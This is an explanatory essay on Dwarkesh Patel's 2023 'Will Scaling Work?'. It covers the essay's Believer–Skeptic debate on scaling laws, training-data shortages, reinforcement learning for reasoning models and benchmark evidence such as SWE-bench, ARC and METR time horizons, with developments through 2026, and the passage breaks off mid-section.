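# Dwarkesh Patel's "Will Scaling Work?": the debate between a believer and a skeptic, and how it has held up

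## What is the essay, and what does it ask?

*Will scaling work?* is an essay that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 26 December 2023. It is about whether companies can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by scaling large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Scaling means training these models with more computing power, more data and more parameters. AGI here means AI that can automate most cognitive labour, including the work of AI researchers. Most of the essay is a debate between two characters Patel made up, Believer and Skeptic. At the end, he gives his own tentative estimate of a 70 percent chance that scaling, helped by better algorithms and hardware, will produce AGI by 2040. He made a bolder forecast in November 2026 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, where he expected superintelligence by 2030.

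Patel was 23 when he wrote the essay. He had hosted a long-form interview show, now called the Dwarkesh Podcast, since he was a computer science student in Texas. *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), his profile in TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, called him vital listening for people who work on the technology.

Patel is a podcast interviewer, and he admitted that other people could write a better essay on the subject but were stopped by confidentiality or opportunity cost. He did have access to people at the AI laboratories. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had told him on the podcast that a shortage of data would probably not block progress, but that he could not explain why. Researchers at the big laboratories were also confident and gave no reasons either. A friend at one of them complained that nobody published anything worth reading any more.

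From this Patel concluded that whatever he did not know would probably make him expect AGI sooner. This inference is shaky because secrecy hides failures as well as successes. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor's *Is AI progress slowing down?* describes three news reports, from about a year after the essay, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Patel did raise the worry in the essay, where Skeptic objects that the confidence of people with an emotional or financial stake in scaling is no substitute for evidence.

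### What scaling means

The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Engineers cut the text into tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and show the model a sequence of them. They then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A large model has billions of parameters. Researchers measure the amount of computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and write 1e25 for 10 to the power 25.

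Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which the essay abbreviates to OOMs. Skeptic complains that people hear "5 OOMs" and think of a fivefold gap, when the gap is 100,000-fold.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so a token given a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a token given a probability of 1/8 has a loss of three. The overall loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better.

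A scaling law is a curve fitted to that number. As training compute *C* goes up, loss *L* comes down along something like

L(C) ≈ E + a·C^(−b)

where *a* and *b* come from the fit and *E* is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove because text is never perfectly predictable. The term with *C* in it is a power law: every tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by the same proportion. Take *b* = 0.05 for illustration. Ten times the compute then leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89 percent, of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold increase leaves 89 percent of that. On logarithmic axes the reducible part is a straight line, and this is the line Believer keeps pointing to. OpenAI researchers described the pattern in 2020. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, quotes their report that some of the trends held over more than seven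 orders of magnitude.

Lambert uses an analogy from chip factories to explain why an 11 percent cut might be worth ten times the money. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and one mistake ruins it. At 99.9 percent reliability per step, the whole task succeeds 36.8 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. So a small improvement in prediction can turn a task from mostly failing to mostly working. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model lacks a skill that the task needs, it will fail at that step every time, and a slightly lower average loss may not help.

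*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's note on training models, restricts the law's clean relationships to parameters, the amount of pretraining data and loss on held-out text. People, including the essay's characters, use "scaling" much more broadly. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) finds that extra compute improved performance overall but by unequal amounts in different domains of knowledge, though its models were trained with between 1e18 and 1e20 FLOP, tiny by commercial standards. Believer's straight line is therefore good evidence about predicting text on average. He and Skeptic mostly argue over whether it is evidence about anything else.

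One more piece of arithmetic matters for the debate. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Two rules of thumb describe the usual choice:

C ≈ 6·N·D  and  D ≈ 20·N

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with roughly two used to make the model's prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The 20 comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Dividing the compute budget between parameters and tokens to minimize loss is called compute-optimal training, or Chinchilla scaling.

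Substituting the second rule into the first gives *C* ≈ 120·*N*². For 1e25 FLOP, that means about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens. For 1e27 FLOP, a hundred times more compute, it means ten times as many of each. The data needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, which is still very fast when compute is growing by orders of magnitude. Patel states the same rule in a footnote, where he says that half of any extra compute should come from more data and half from more parameters, meaning half of the orders of magnitude. A laboratory short of text can depart from the rule by training a bigger model on fewer tokens. Patel thought this could make up for a slight shortage, but nothing close to a 100,000-fold one.

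### Late 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before the essay came out (Believer says eight). Narayanan and colleagues recall that after the release, the dominant story in the technology world was that continued scaling would lead to AGI and then superintelligence. Google announced Gemini Ultra shortly before the essay appeared. Skeptic cites an estimate that the model used almost five times GPT-4's compute for about the same scores, and takes this as a sign of a plateau. Believer thinks Google just hadn't caught up with OpenAI's algorithms.

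In December 2023, when the essay appeared, nobody outside the laboratories had yet used a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. The first that the public could try, OpenAI's o1, appeared in September 2024. Much of the essay's debate is about whether reinforcement learning (RL), training that rewards a model for good outputs, can give a language model abilities it did not already have. Skeptic could still say that no one had demonstrated this, and Believer could answer only that researchers had barely started trying.

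### The order of the debate

Skeptic opens the debate with data, claiming that good text will run out within a year and that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 1e35 FLOP and far more text than exists. The proposed solution is synthetic data, which models produce themselves, or self-play, Patel's term for any loop in which a model's outputs are judged and the model learns from them. Skeptic doubts that models can judge their own reasoning well enough, or that anyone could pay for the search involved. Believer expects the approach to work, partly because everything else in the field has been so easy.

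Next they argue about whether scaling has even worked so far. Believer cites the smooth scaling curves and OpenAI's report that it predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Skeptic accepts the curves but denies that they measure what matters. He argues that models do well on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that reward memory and fail the ones that demand long independent work.

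The third exchange is about whether models understand the world. Believer argues that predicting text well requires grasping what produced it, so continuing a physics book requires some understanding of physics. Skeptic answers that a good compression of human knowledge may not be able to produce new knowledge. Believer then drops the theoretical argument and says we can rely on the trend line without a full explanation, just as engineers built steam engines a century before anyone fully understood thermodynamics.

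Patel then sets aside "the alter-egos" and gives his own verdict. An appendix covers two subjects that he says he does not understand well enough to draw conclusions from.

The appendix begins by discussing whether models can learn by insight. Neural networks sometimes show "grokking", in which a network that keeps training on the same examples long after memorising them learns to handle new cases too. An unattributed optimistic passage proposes that larger models will get better at this until they learn by insight as people do. Skeptic replies that a child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system at once sees the night sky differently. He says a model with no astronomy in its training could not do that from one copy of Copernicus, because training changes a model through many small adjustments.

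Only Believer discusses primate brains. He cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that a human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain enlarged to that size. Larger rodent brains, by contrast, have far fewer neurons than their mass would suggest. Believer compares primate brains to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which gains more from added scale than the older designs it replaced. The analogy shows that some designs benefit from enlargement much more than others, and perhaps that evolution found one, but it cannot show how far scaling will improve the transformer.

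The two characters have unequal burdens of proof. Believer has to show that the supply of useful training data can keep growing, that lower loss brings general ability, and that both happen at a price someone will pay. He doesn't have to show that scaling alone is enough, because Patel also counts better algorithms and hardware on his side. Skeptic has to show that only one of these claims fails, but the failure must be permanent. A delay is not enough, because Patel gives the other 30 percent to the outcome where language models and everything roughly like them fail. If a language model led to AGI in 2055, neither character would be right.

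### Reception

*Will Scaling Work?* had drawn 40 comments on Patel's site by 4 February 2024, when Vasco Grilo reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it got a modest score of 19. In January a reader had asked for a version on the podcast feed, and the Dwarkesh Podcast now carries a narration of just under 26 minutes. The essay has stayed fairly popular, and by early 2026 it ranked sixth among the top posts on Patel's site, above many of his interviews.

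Lambert wrote the one substantial published reply, *How scaling changes model behavior*, which appeared on Interconnects on 9 October 2024. He agreed with Patel's 70 and 30 percent but not with the outcomes Patel attached to them. For Lambert, "scaling works" means only that loss keeps falling, and "the AGI part is fiction." If scaling stops working, what follows will depend on how the curve bends and how much people can still get out of existing methods. This seems right about the scaling laws themselves, which have no term for job automation. The objection is less damaging to Patel than it sounds, since Skeptic raises the same gap between loss and general ability, and Patel concedes in his verdict that it is debatable how general the benchmarks are.

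Lambert also called Patel a proponent of scaling. Some commenters criticized Patel for figures that he had given to Skeptic, which makes a few of their objections look more personal than they are. The main objections were that 1e35 FLOP is an upper bound on the compute required, not a minimum, that test questions may have leaked into the training data and inflated the scores, and that the verdict rests on scaling's track record rather than on the preceding debate.

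## Would training data run out, and could models make their own?

Skeptic's complaint about data starts from his figure of 1e35 FLOP for an AI that can reliably write a scientific paper, which he treats as the minimum skill needed to automate AI research. Under the rules of thumb for compute-optimal training, *C* ≈ 120·*N*², where *C* is training compute in FLOP and *N* is the number of parameters, and a model needs 20 tokens of text per parameter. A model trained with 1e35 FLOP would therefore have about 2.9e16 parameters and need about 5.8e17 tokens.

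OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses an outside estimate of about 5e25 FLOP. By the same rules, that means about 1.3e13 tokens. Skeptic's model would need 2 billion times as much compute as GPT-4 and 45,000 times as much text, roughly the nine and five orders of magnitude that he complains about.

He presents the five orders of magnitude as the gap between the data we need and the data we have. But he seems to be comparing what we need with what GPT-4 used, and the internet holds much more text than that. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock at about 4e14 tokens, which makes the shortage about 1,400-fold, or three orders of magnitude. Collecting more web pages couldn't fill that smaller gap either.

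### Where the 1e35 comes from

The figure comes from the Direct Approach, a method that Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of the research group Epoch AI proposed in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. They reason that a model can do a person's work if it imitates that work so well that a trained expert can't tell the difference over a long stretch. They then use scaling laws to calculate the compute needed for an imitation that good.

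The reducible part of a model's loss determines how easily a perfect judge could tell its writing from a human's. Suppose the loss is δ bits per token above the irreducible minimum. A perfect judge reading a human's paper gathers, on average, δ bits of evidence per token that the model did not write it. With δ = 0.001, a paper of 10,000 tokens yields 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, so the judge can easily tell the two apart. With δ = 0.0001, the same paper yields one bit, or odds of only 2 to 1. Real experts notice less than a perfect judge would, so a model could fool them with a higher loss.

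One commenter under the essay objected that Patel had the meaning of the figure almost backwards. Barnett and Besiroglu offer an upper bound, because training a model to mimic people doing a task may take far more compute than other ways of making it good at that task. The commenter compared training by imitation to learning mathematics by finishing truncated proofs against a timer, with no chance to stop and think or correct a mistake. Another reader replied that the essay's wording could be read as a central estimate, and that the number was "pretty made up" anyway. The first commenter then mostly retracted the criticism, asking only for clearer wording, and granted that the true figure could be higher, since the scaling laws describe internet text and not scientific reasoning, but still expected it to be far lower.

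I think the original objection was better. In *Will scaling work?*, Skeptic says "we'll need" 1e35 FLOP, and both of his gaps depend on that figure. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) also describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold. If 1e30 FLOP were enough, the model would need about 1.8e15 tokens, less than five times the usable stock.

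### How much text is left

Skeptic expected good text to run out in 2024. The first version of *Will we run out of data?* had forecast that high-quality language data would probably run out before 2026. In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues instead expected the largest models to use the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

They multiply the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, then divide by four bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, their median is 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is junk, and they judge that a developer could keep only 10 to 40 percent of it without losing performance. But a model can read the same text more than once, which they estimate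 could stretch the supply up to fivefold, so the two corrections roughly cancel. Training sets had reached about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would take them to about 330 trillion.

The forecast assumes compute-optimal training, which would exhaust the stock at about 5e28 FLOP. Companies have since moved to training smaller models on more text, because smaller models cost less to run. Patel and Han say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) that leading models now use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. At that ratio, a training run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 180 trillion tokens, and a run of only 5e26 would use the entire usable stock. So the shortage Skeptic worried about is real and fairly close, though it did not come in 2024 and would arrive long before training runs reach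 1e35 FLOP.

None of the other sources of text is very promising. Private messages and closed social platforms might delay the shortage by a year and a half, but using them would seriously compromise privacy. Villalobos and colleagues also calculate that paying 10 million people to type full time would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Better training text has improved efficiency more than better model design has. Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public body of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 1e19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Improvements in data raised efficiency 12.0-fold, meaning that the newer data gave the same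 performance with a twelfth of the compute, while improvements in model design raised it 3.7-fold.

The gain came from better data, not simply more of it. The 2019 collection, made of web pages linked from Reddit, already had about 9 billion tokens, more than the 6 billion or so that a compute-optimal run of 1e19 FLOP needs. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out the text that would help a model most. Skeptic's calculation treats every token as equally useful, an assumption this experiment shows can be badly wrong.

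It is much less clear how far the result carries over to large models. Patel and Han's biggest runs used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 1e26 run. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for a big model, which has room to absorb mediocre text, and that discarding too much forces the model to train repeatedly on what remains. They also point out that better model design may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which their experiment could not measure. A twelvefold gain is also only about one order of magnitude, and Skeptic had already allowed for one-off improvements of this kind.

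### Why models need so much of it

Skeptic also argues that a model that learns from so much text and still reasons poorly isn't generalising. Patel returned to this point in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and by then he was arguing much of Skeptic's side himself. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or between 50,000 and a million times as many. At the human rate, a person would need more than a million years to take in GPT-4's estimated 13 trillion training tokens, far longer than the 20,000 years Skeptic gives.

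In a footnote to the 2023 essay, Believer attributes the gap to evolution, saying that people start life with knowledge distilled into their genes while models start with nothing. Patel now rejects that explanation because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, only 1 or 2 percent of which codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something more like good settings for learning. He also denies that sight and sound explain the gap, since people born blind or deaf still become generally intelligent.

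Could a bigger model close the gap? The Chinchilla scaling law splits the reducible loss into two parts, one for parameters and one for data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. In a compute-optimal model, the parameter term is β/α times the data term, or about 0.82 times. Making the model infinitely large removes the parameter term, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss is back where it started. The data can therefore shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten. On this law, no amount of added size brings a model anywhere near human sample efficiency.

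That is a serious problem for anyone who expects models to learn the way people do. It matters less to a company selling them, which, as Patel says, can train a model once, very wastefully, and spread the cost over billions of uses.

### Learning from their own answers

Self-play is the essay's proposed solution to the data shortage, and Skeptic has two objections to it. First, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could learn from games against itself because every game ended in a win or a loss, but original reasoning has no such result to check. Second, the search would take too much compute, since AlphaGo needed an enormous amount for one board game and a language model would have to search "the space of all possible human thought."

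Believer replies that a model only has to be better at judging reasoning than at producing it, and he thinks GPT-4 already was. He also argues that RL gets easier once a model succeeds occasionally. If it writes a correct 500-line program once in 100 tries, a trainer can reward that success, and the rate climbs to 10 in 100, then 90. The trainer can then move on to 1,000-line programs.

This is close to what happened. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes training a reasoning model on questions with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program checks each one against the known solution or runs the code. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is right and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The average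 is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer a weight of +3.9 and each wrong one a weight of −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Believer's condition that the model sometimes succeeds is therefore essential. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, about 15 percent of such groups contain a right answer. If it succeeds once in a million, only about one group in 60,000 does. DeepSeek started from a model that scored 15.6 percent on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and raised its score to 71.0 percent with RL alone. Skeptic was partly right about search. DeepSeek tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, but it failed because text can continue in far more ways than a board game and it was hard to train a model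 to judge half-finished answers. However, R1 got its results without tree search.

Skeptic also claims that RL only brings out abilities a model already has. The best support for this comes from Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They let models attempt each problem many times, before and after RL, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and often did better when given hundreds. RL seemed to make a model find its existing solutions more reliably while narrowing the range it would try.

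Two replies came within months. Wen and colleagues objected that a model given hundreds of tries can reach the right number through bad reasoning (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). When they counted only attempts with sound reasoning, the RL-trained models stayed ahead. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia ran RL for much longer and on more varied tasks (*ProRL*, 2025). On some of those tasks, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded.

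The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. A model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90 percent of the time will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the rate to 99 percent per step, the model will succeed 37 percent of the time. Even if the proof was latent in the first model, hardly anyone could have got it out.

Results from the big laboratories support this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss can't reflect such a gain because it depends only on the first stage of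 training. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), from a Japanese news site, reports another comparison from Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, which is even harder to reconcile with the view that pretraining is everything.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. He notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and that a change in how it splits text into tokens might have distorted the comparison. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, pretraining has since picked up again, with OpenAI's loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026.

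OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still holds a milder version of Skeptic's view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. But this view no longer supports Skeptic's conclusion, because harnessing has turned out to be so useful.

As Skeptic saw, though, RL is limited by how little information the reward provides. One reader of the essay suspected that feeding a model its own output could add no information, and another replied that the reward adds information from outside. The second reader was right, but a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit on average, however long the answer, and only about 0.08 bits when one attempt in 100 succeeds. Patel says that models may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Companies also pay hundreds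 of experts for each skill to write examples and marking schemes, which costs the industry billions of dollars a year.

Even that may not be enough where no program can check the answer. Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data promising in mathematics, programming and games, but much less certain elsewhere. Models trained repeatedly on unchecked output can drift towards uniform, unrealistic text, although mixing in human writing helps. Patel and Han didn't test it themselves. They say pretraining progress will stall if the benefits of synthetic data prove small, but they have no particular reason to expect that.

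### How much compute it took

Skeptic's estimate of nine orders of magnitude has held up worst. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that were ahead of all other models when they came out. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes RL. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

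The same amount of compute produces a better model now than it did in 2023, so the raw figures aren't a fair comparison. Epoch AI treats better algorithms as a separate input when it turns the Direct Approach into a forecast. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over three years that is a 216-fold gain, which makes 1e26 FLOP equivalent to about 2e28 FLOP in 2023 terms, still nearly seven orders of magnitude below 1e35. At the slower rate that Villalobos and colleagues use, about 2.5-fold a year, the gap is closer to eight orders of magnitude.

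Meanwhile, a model has written a very good scientific paper. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved rule for moving points) on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the single point zero and the whole space. Claude's paper constructs an operator that does not. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes the author as an internal research model, whose work Anthropic's staff read, confirmed and made easier to follow. The computer-checkable version of the proof passed three separate checkers.

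Anthropic has not said how much compute that model took, but it can't have been anywhere near 1e35 FLOP. Even at ten trillion operations per joule, which is more than today's chips achieve, a training run of that size would use as much electricity as the world uses in about 90 years.

One paper doesn't prove that the model is reliable, which Skeptic also required. Mathematics is also the subject best suited to RL, because a computer can check a proof. No such checker exists for a historian's argument or a new theory in economics. For that kind of work, the Direct Approach's harder test, writing that an expert can't tell from a person's, may be closer to what people want.

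## Did better scores show general ability?

Believer argues that scaling already works because loss has followed a precise curve through millionfold increases in compute, and benchmark performance has improved consistently over eight orders of magnitude. Skeptic replies that nobody cares about next-token prediction for its own sake, and that models already beat people at it. He asks whether the loss curve tracks general ability. Believer answers that larger models reliably scored higher on MMLU, BIG-bench and HumanEval.

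MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. One question, which Skeptic picked at random, is who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born (Harry Truman). BIG-bench collects over 200 tasks from hundreds of researchers. In one, the model has to name a film from a row of emojis, such as a girl and three fish for *Finding Nemo*. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python functions, such as one that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold.

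Skeptic says the first Google result would answer almost any MMLU or BIG-bench question, so a high score shows only that the model has memorized material from the internet. He also thinks scores have stalled, because Gemini Ultra barely beat GPT-4 with almost five times the compute. The second point is weak. If loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier illustration, five times the compute still leaves 92 percent of the reducible loss, so the two models should get similar scores.

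His better argument is that models failed the tests that demanded more than recall. He names two benchmarks and one embarrassing habit.

SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a problem reported by a user, such as a function that crashes on an empty list. The model has to find and fix the fault, and the fix counts only if the project's tests then pass. In *Will scaling work?*, Skeptic says GPT-4 fixed 1.7 percent of the problems and Claude 2 fixed 4.8 percent.

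ARC shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to fill every area enclosed by green squares with yellow. Most people find this easy, but Skeptic says models "aren't even in the running."

Skeptic takes the reversal curse as a failure of understanding. A model that could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, often could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. "The Reversal Curse" found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. The paper also found that models had no trouble reversing a fact when it was in the prompt, so the fault seems to lie in how training stores facts.

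### Could anyone tell?

One commenter under the essay argued that the debate was premature because nobody can judge whether a model generalises without knowing its training data, which the big companies keep secret. Microsoft researchers had been impressed that GPT-4 could draw animals in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and presumed that its training data contained no such drawings. The commenter had made LaTeX art as an undergraduate and knew that the internet was full of it. In a parody paper that made the same point, a tiny model beat all the large ones after training on the test questions.

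Another reader, who had used GPT-4 to classify suspicious emails in private data, said it did very well on new attacks that had slipped past most filters, better than some trained analysts but not the senior ones. The commenter answered that useful isn't the same as intelligent, and that ARC could no longer settle the question because its puzzles were now online too.

The email evidence is stronger than the commenter acknowledged. A new attack can't be in the training data, although it may closely resemble old attacks that are. The commenter was right that published tests become less useful over time, and most important tests now use hidden questions.

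### Software work

The scores that Skeptic quotes came from models that had to write a whole repair in one go, without running any code. In spring 2024 the Princeton researchers behind SWE-bench gave GPT-4 Turbo tools for opening files, editing them and running tests. Its score rose from 1.3 to 12.5 percent with no further training. By August 2025 the best score was about 75 percent, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on LessWrong. That figure is for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 items left after human reviewers removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Tools account for the first part of the rise and better models for the rest, though outsiders can't separate the effects of RL and pretraining.

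A repair can also pass the tests and still be bad. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that many repairs that pass SWE-bench would not be merged into the project's code. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tries to avoid both this problem and leakage by using tasks from private company codebases, such as correcting a billing system. The best entry, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, completed 38.8 percent. This lower score doesn't prove that models had memorised the public test, because the benchmark has only ten tasks and they may be harder than SWE-bench's.

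Skeptic also complained that no common benchmark measured whether a model could do a job over the course of a month. METR's time horizon comes closest. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to a model's success rate:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is how long a task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR puts GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. GPT-5 succeeded 80 percent of the time on 25-minute tasks, which makes β about 0.8. The same curve gives it roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 3 percent chance of completing a month-long one, though a month is far longer than any task METR tested.

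GPT-4's horizon had been a few minutes. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, discusses a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than four months after GPT-5. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities had also become harder to measure. Five hours is still far short of Skeptic's month, but the models plainly have a chance of reaching it.

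### ARC and its successors

ARC matters most to the argument about generality because François Chollet designed it so that memorization would help little. On Patel's podcast in June 2024, he argued that a model can become skilled at familiar tasks by storing enough examples, and that scaling increases that skill. But he defined intelligence as the ability to pick up an unfamiliar task from very little data. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule, and solving it takes only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects and counting.

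Patel argued Believer's side. He asked whether a model that matched people on ARC within a year would mean the field was on track for AGI. Chollet said it quite possibly would, but he wanted to see a model do it without training on masses of similar puzzles.

Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent within a set spending limit and 88 percent with far more computation per puzzle. GPT-4o had scored about 5 percent. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, so it didn't quite meet Chollet's condition. The gain came from RL and from letting the model reason for longer. A bigger pretraining run contributed little, since o3's pretraining loss was about the same as GPT-4o's.

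By then, Chollet's organisation had planned a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are more difficult to solve by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. The winner of its 2025 contest scored 24.03 percent. A year later, the winner scored 91.25 percent and four teams passed 85 percent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

The result is more informative about scale because contestants have to run their systems offline on modest hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard using four inexpensive chips for twelve hours. Its model has 176 billion parameters, almost the same number as GPT-3 had in 2020. Several copies of the model write and test small programs that might express a puzzle's rule, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits a combination of design,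 training and software choices rather than any single one.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an agent has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. People can solve every game. Early scores were low, and OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, because the model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem about whether a set of loops can cover every link of a network exactly twice. The main problem was forgetting, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled once the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

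ARC Prize then measured the effect itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to save, and 99.9 percent with software that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 percent by building a more elaborate system around it.

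These results count against Skeptic, because the games are new to the model and memorised facts are little use in them. But they only partly support Believer. If better software can raise a model's score from 30 to 100 percent, neither score measures the model alone, and pretraining scale explains only part of the progress.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capabilities. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within the same few months, so the index can't show which of them caused the faster rise. Progress did not speed up on one benchmark, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Recent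 RL has not concentrated on that kind of setting, so some of the faster progress may be narrower than the index suggests.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist adds that the 2024 speed-up was specific to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL on reasoning caused both, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

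### The loss curve

News reports in late 2024 about trouble at the big laboratories suggested that the curve Believer had relied on was flattening. OpenAI's next big model, then called Orion, reportedly improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, whom Patel's essay lists among the people who foresaw progress through scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

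Outsiders could not check this until November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on code it had kept out of their training. It reported the losses as log-perplexity, which is pretraining loss in natural logarithms.

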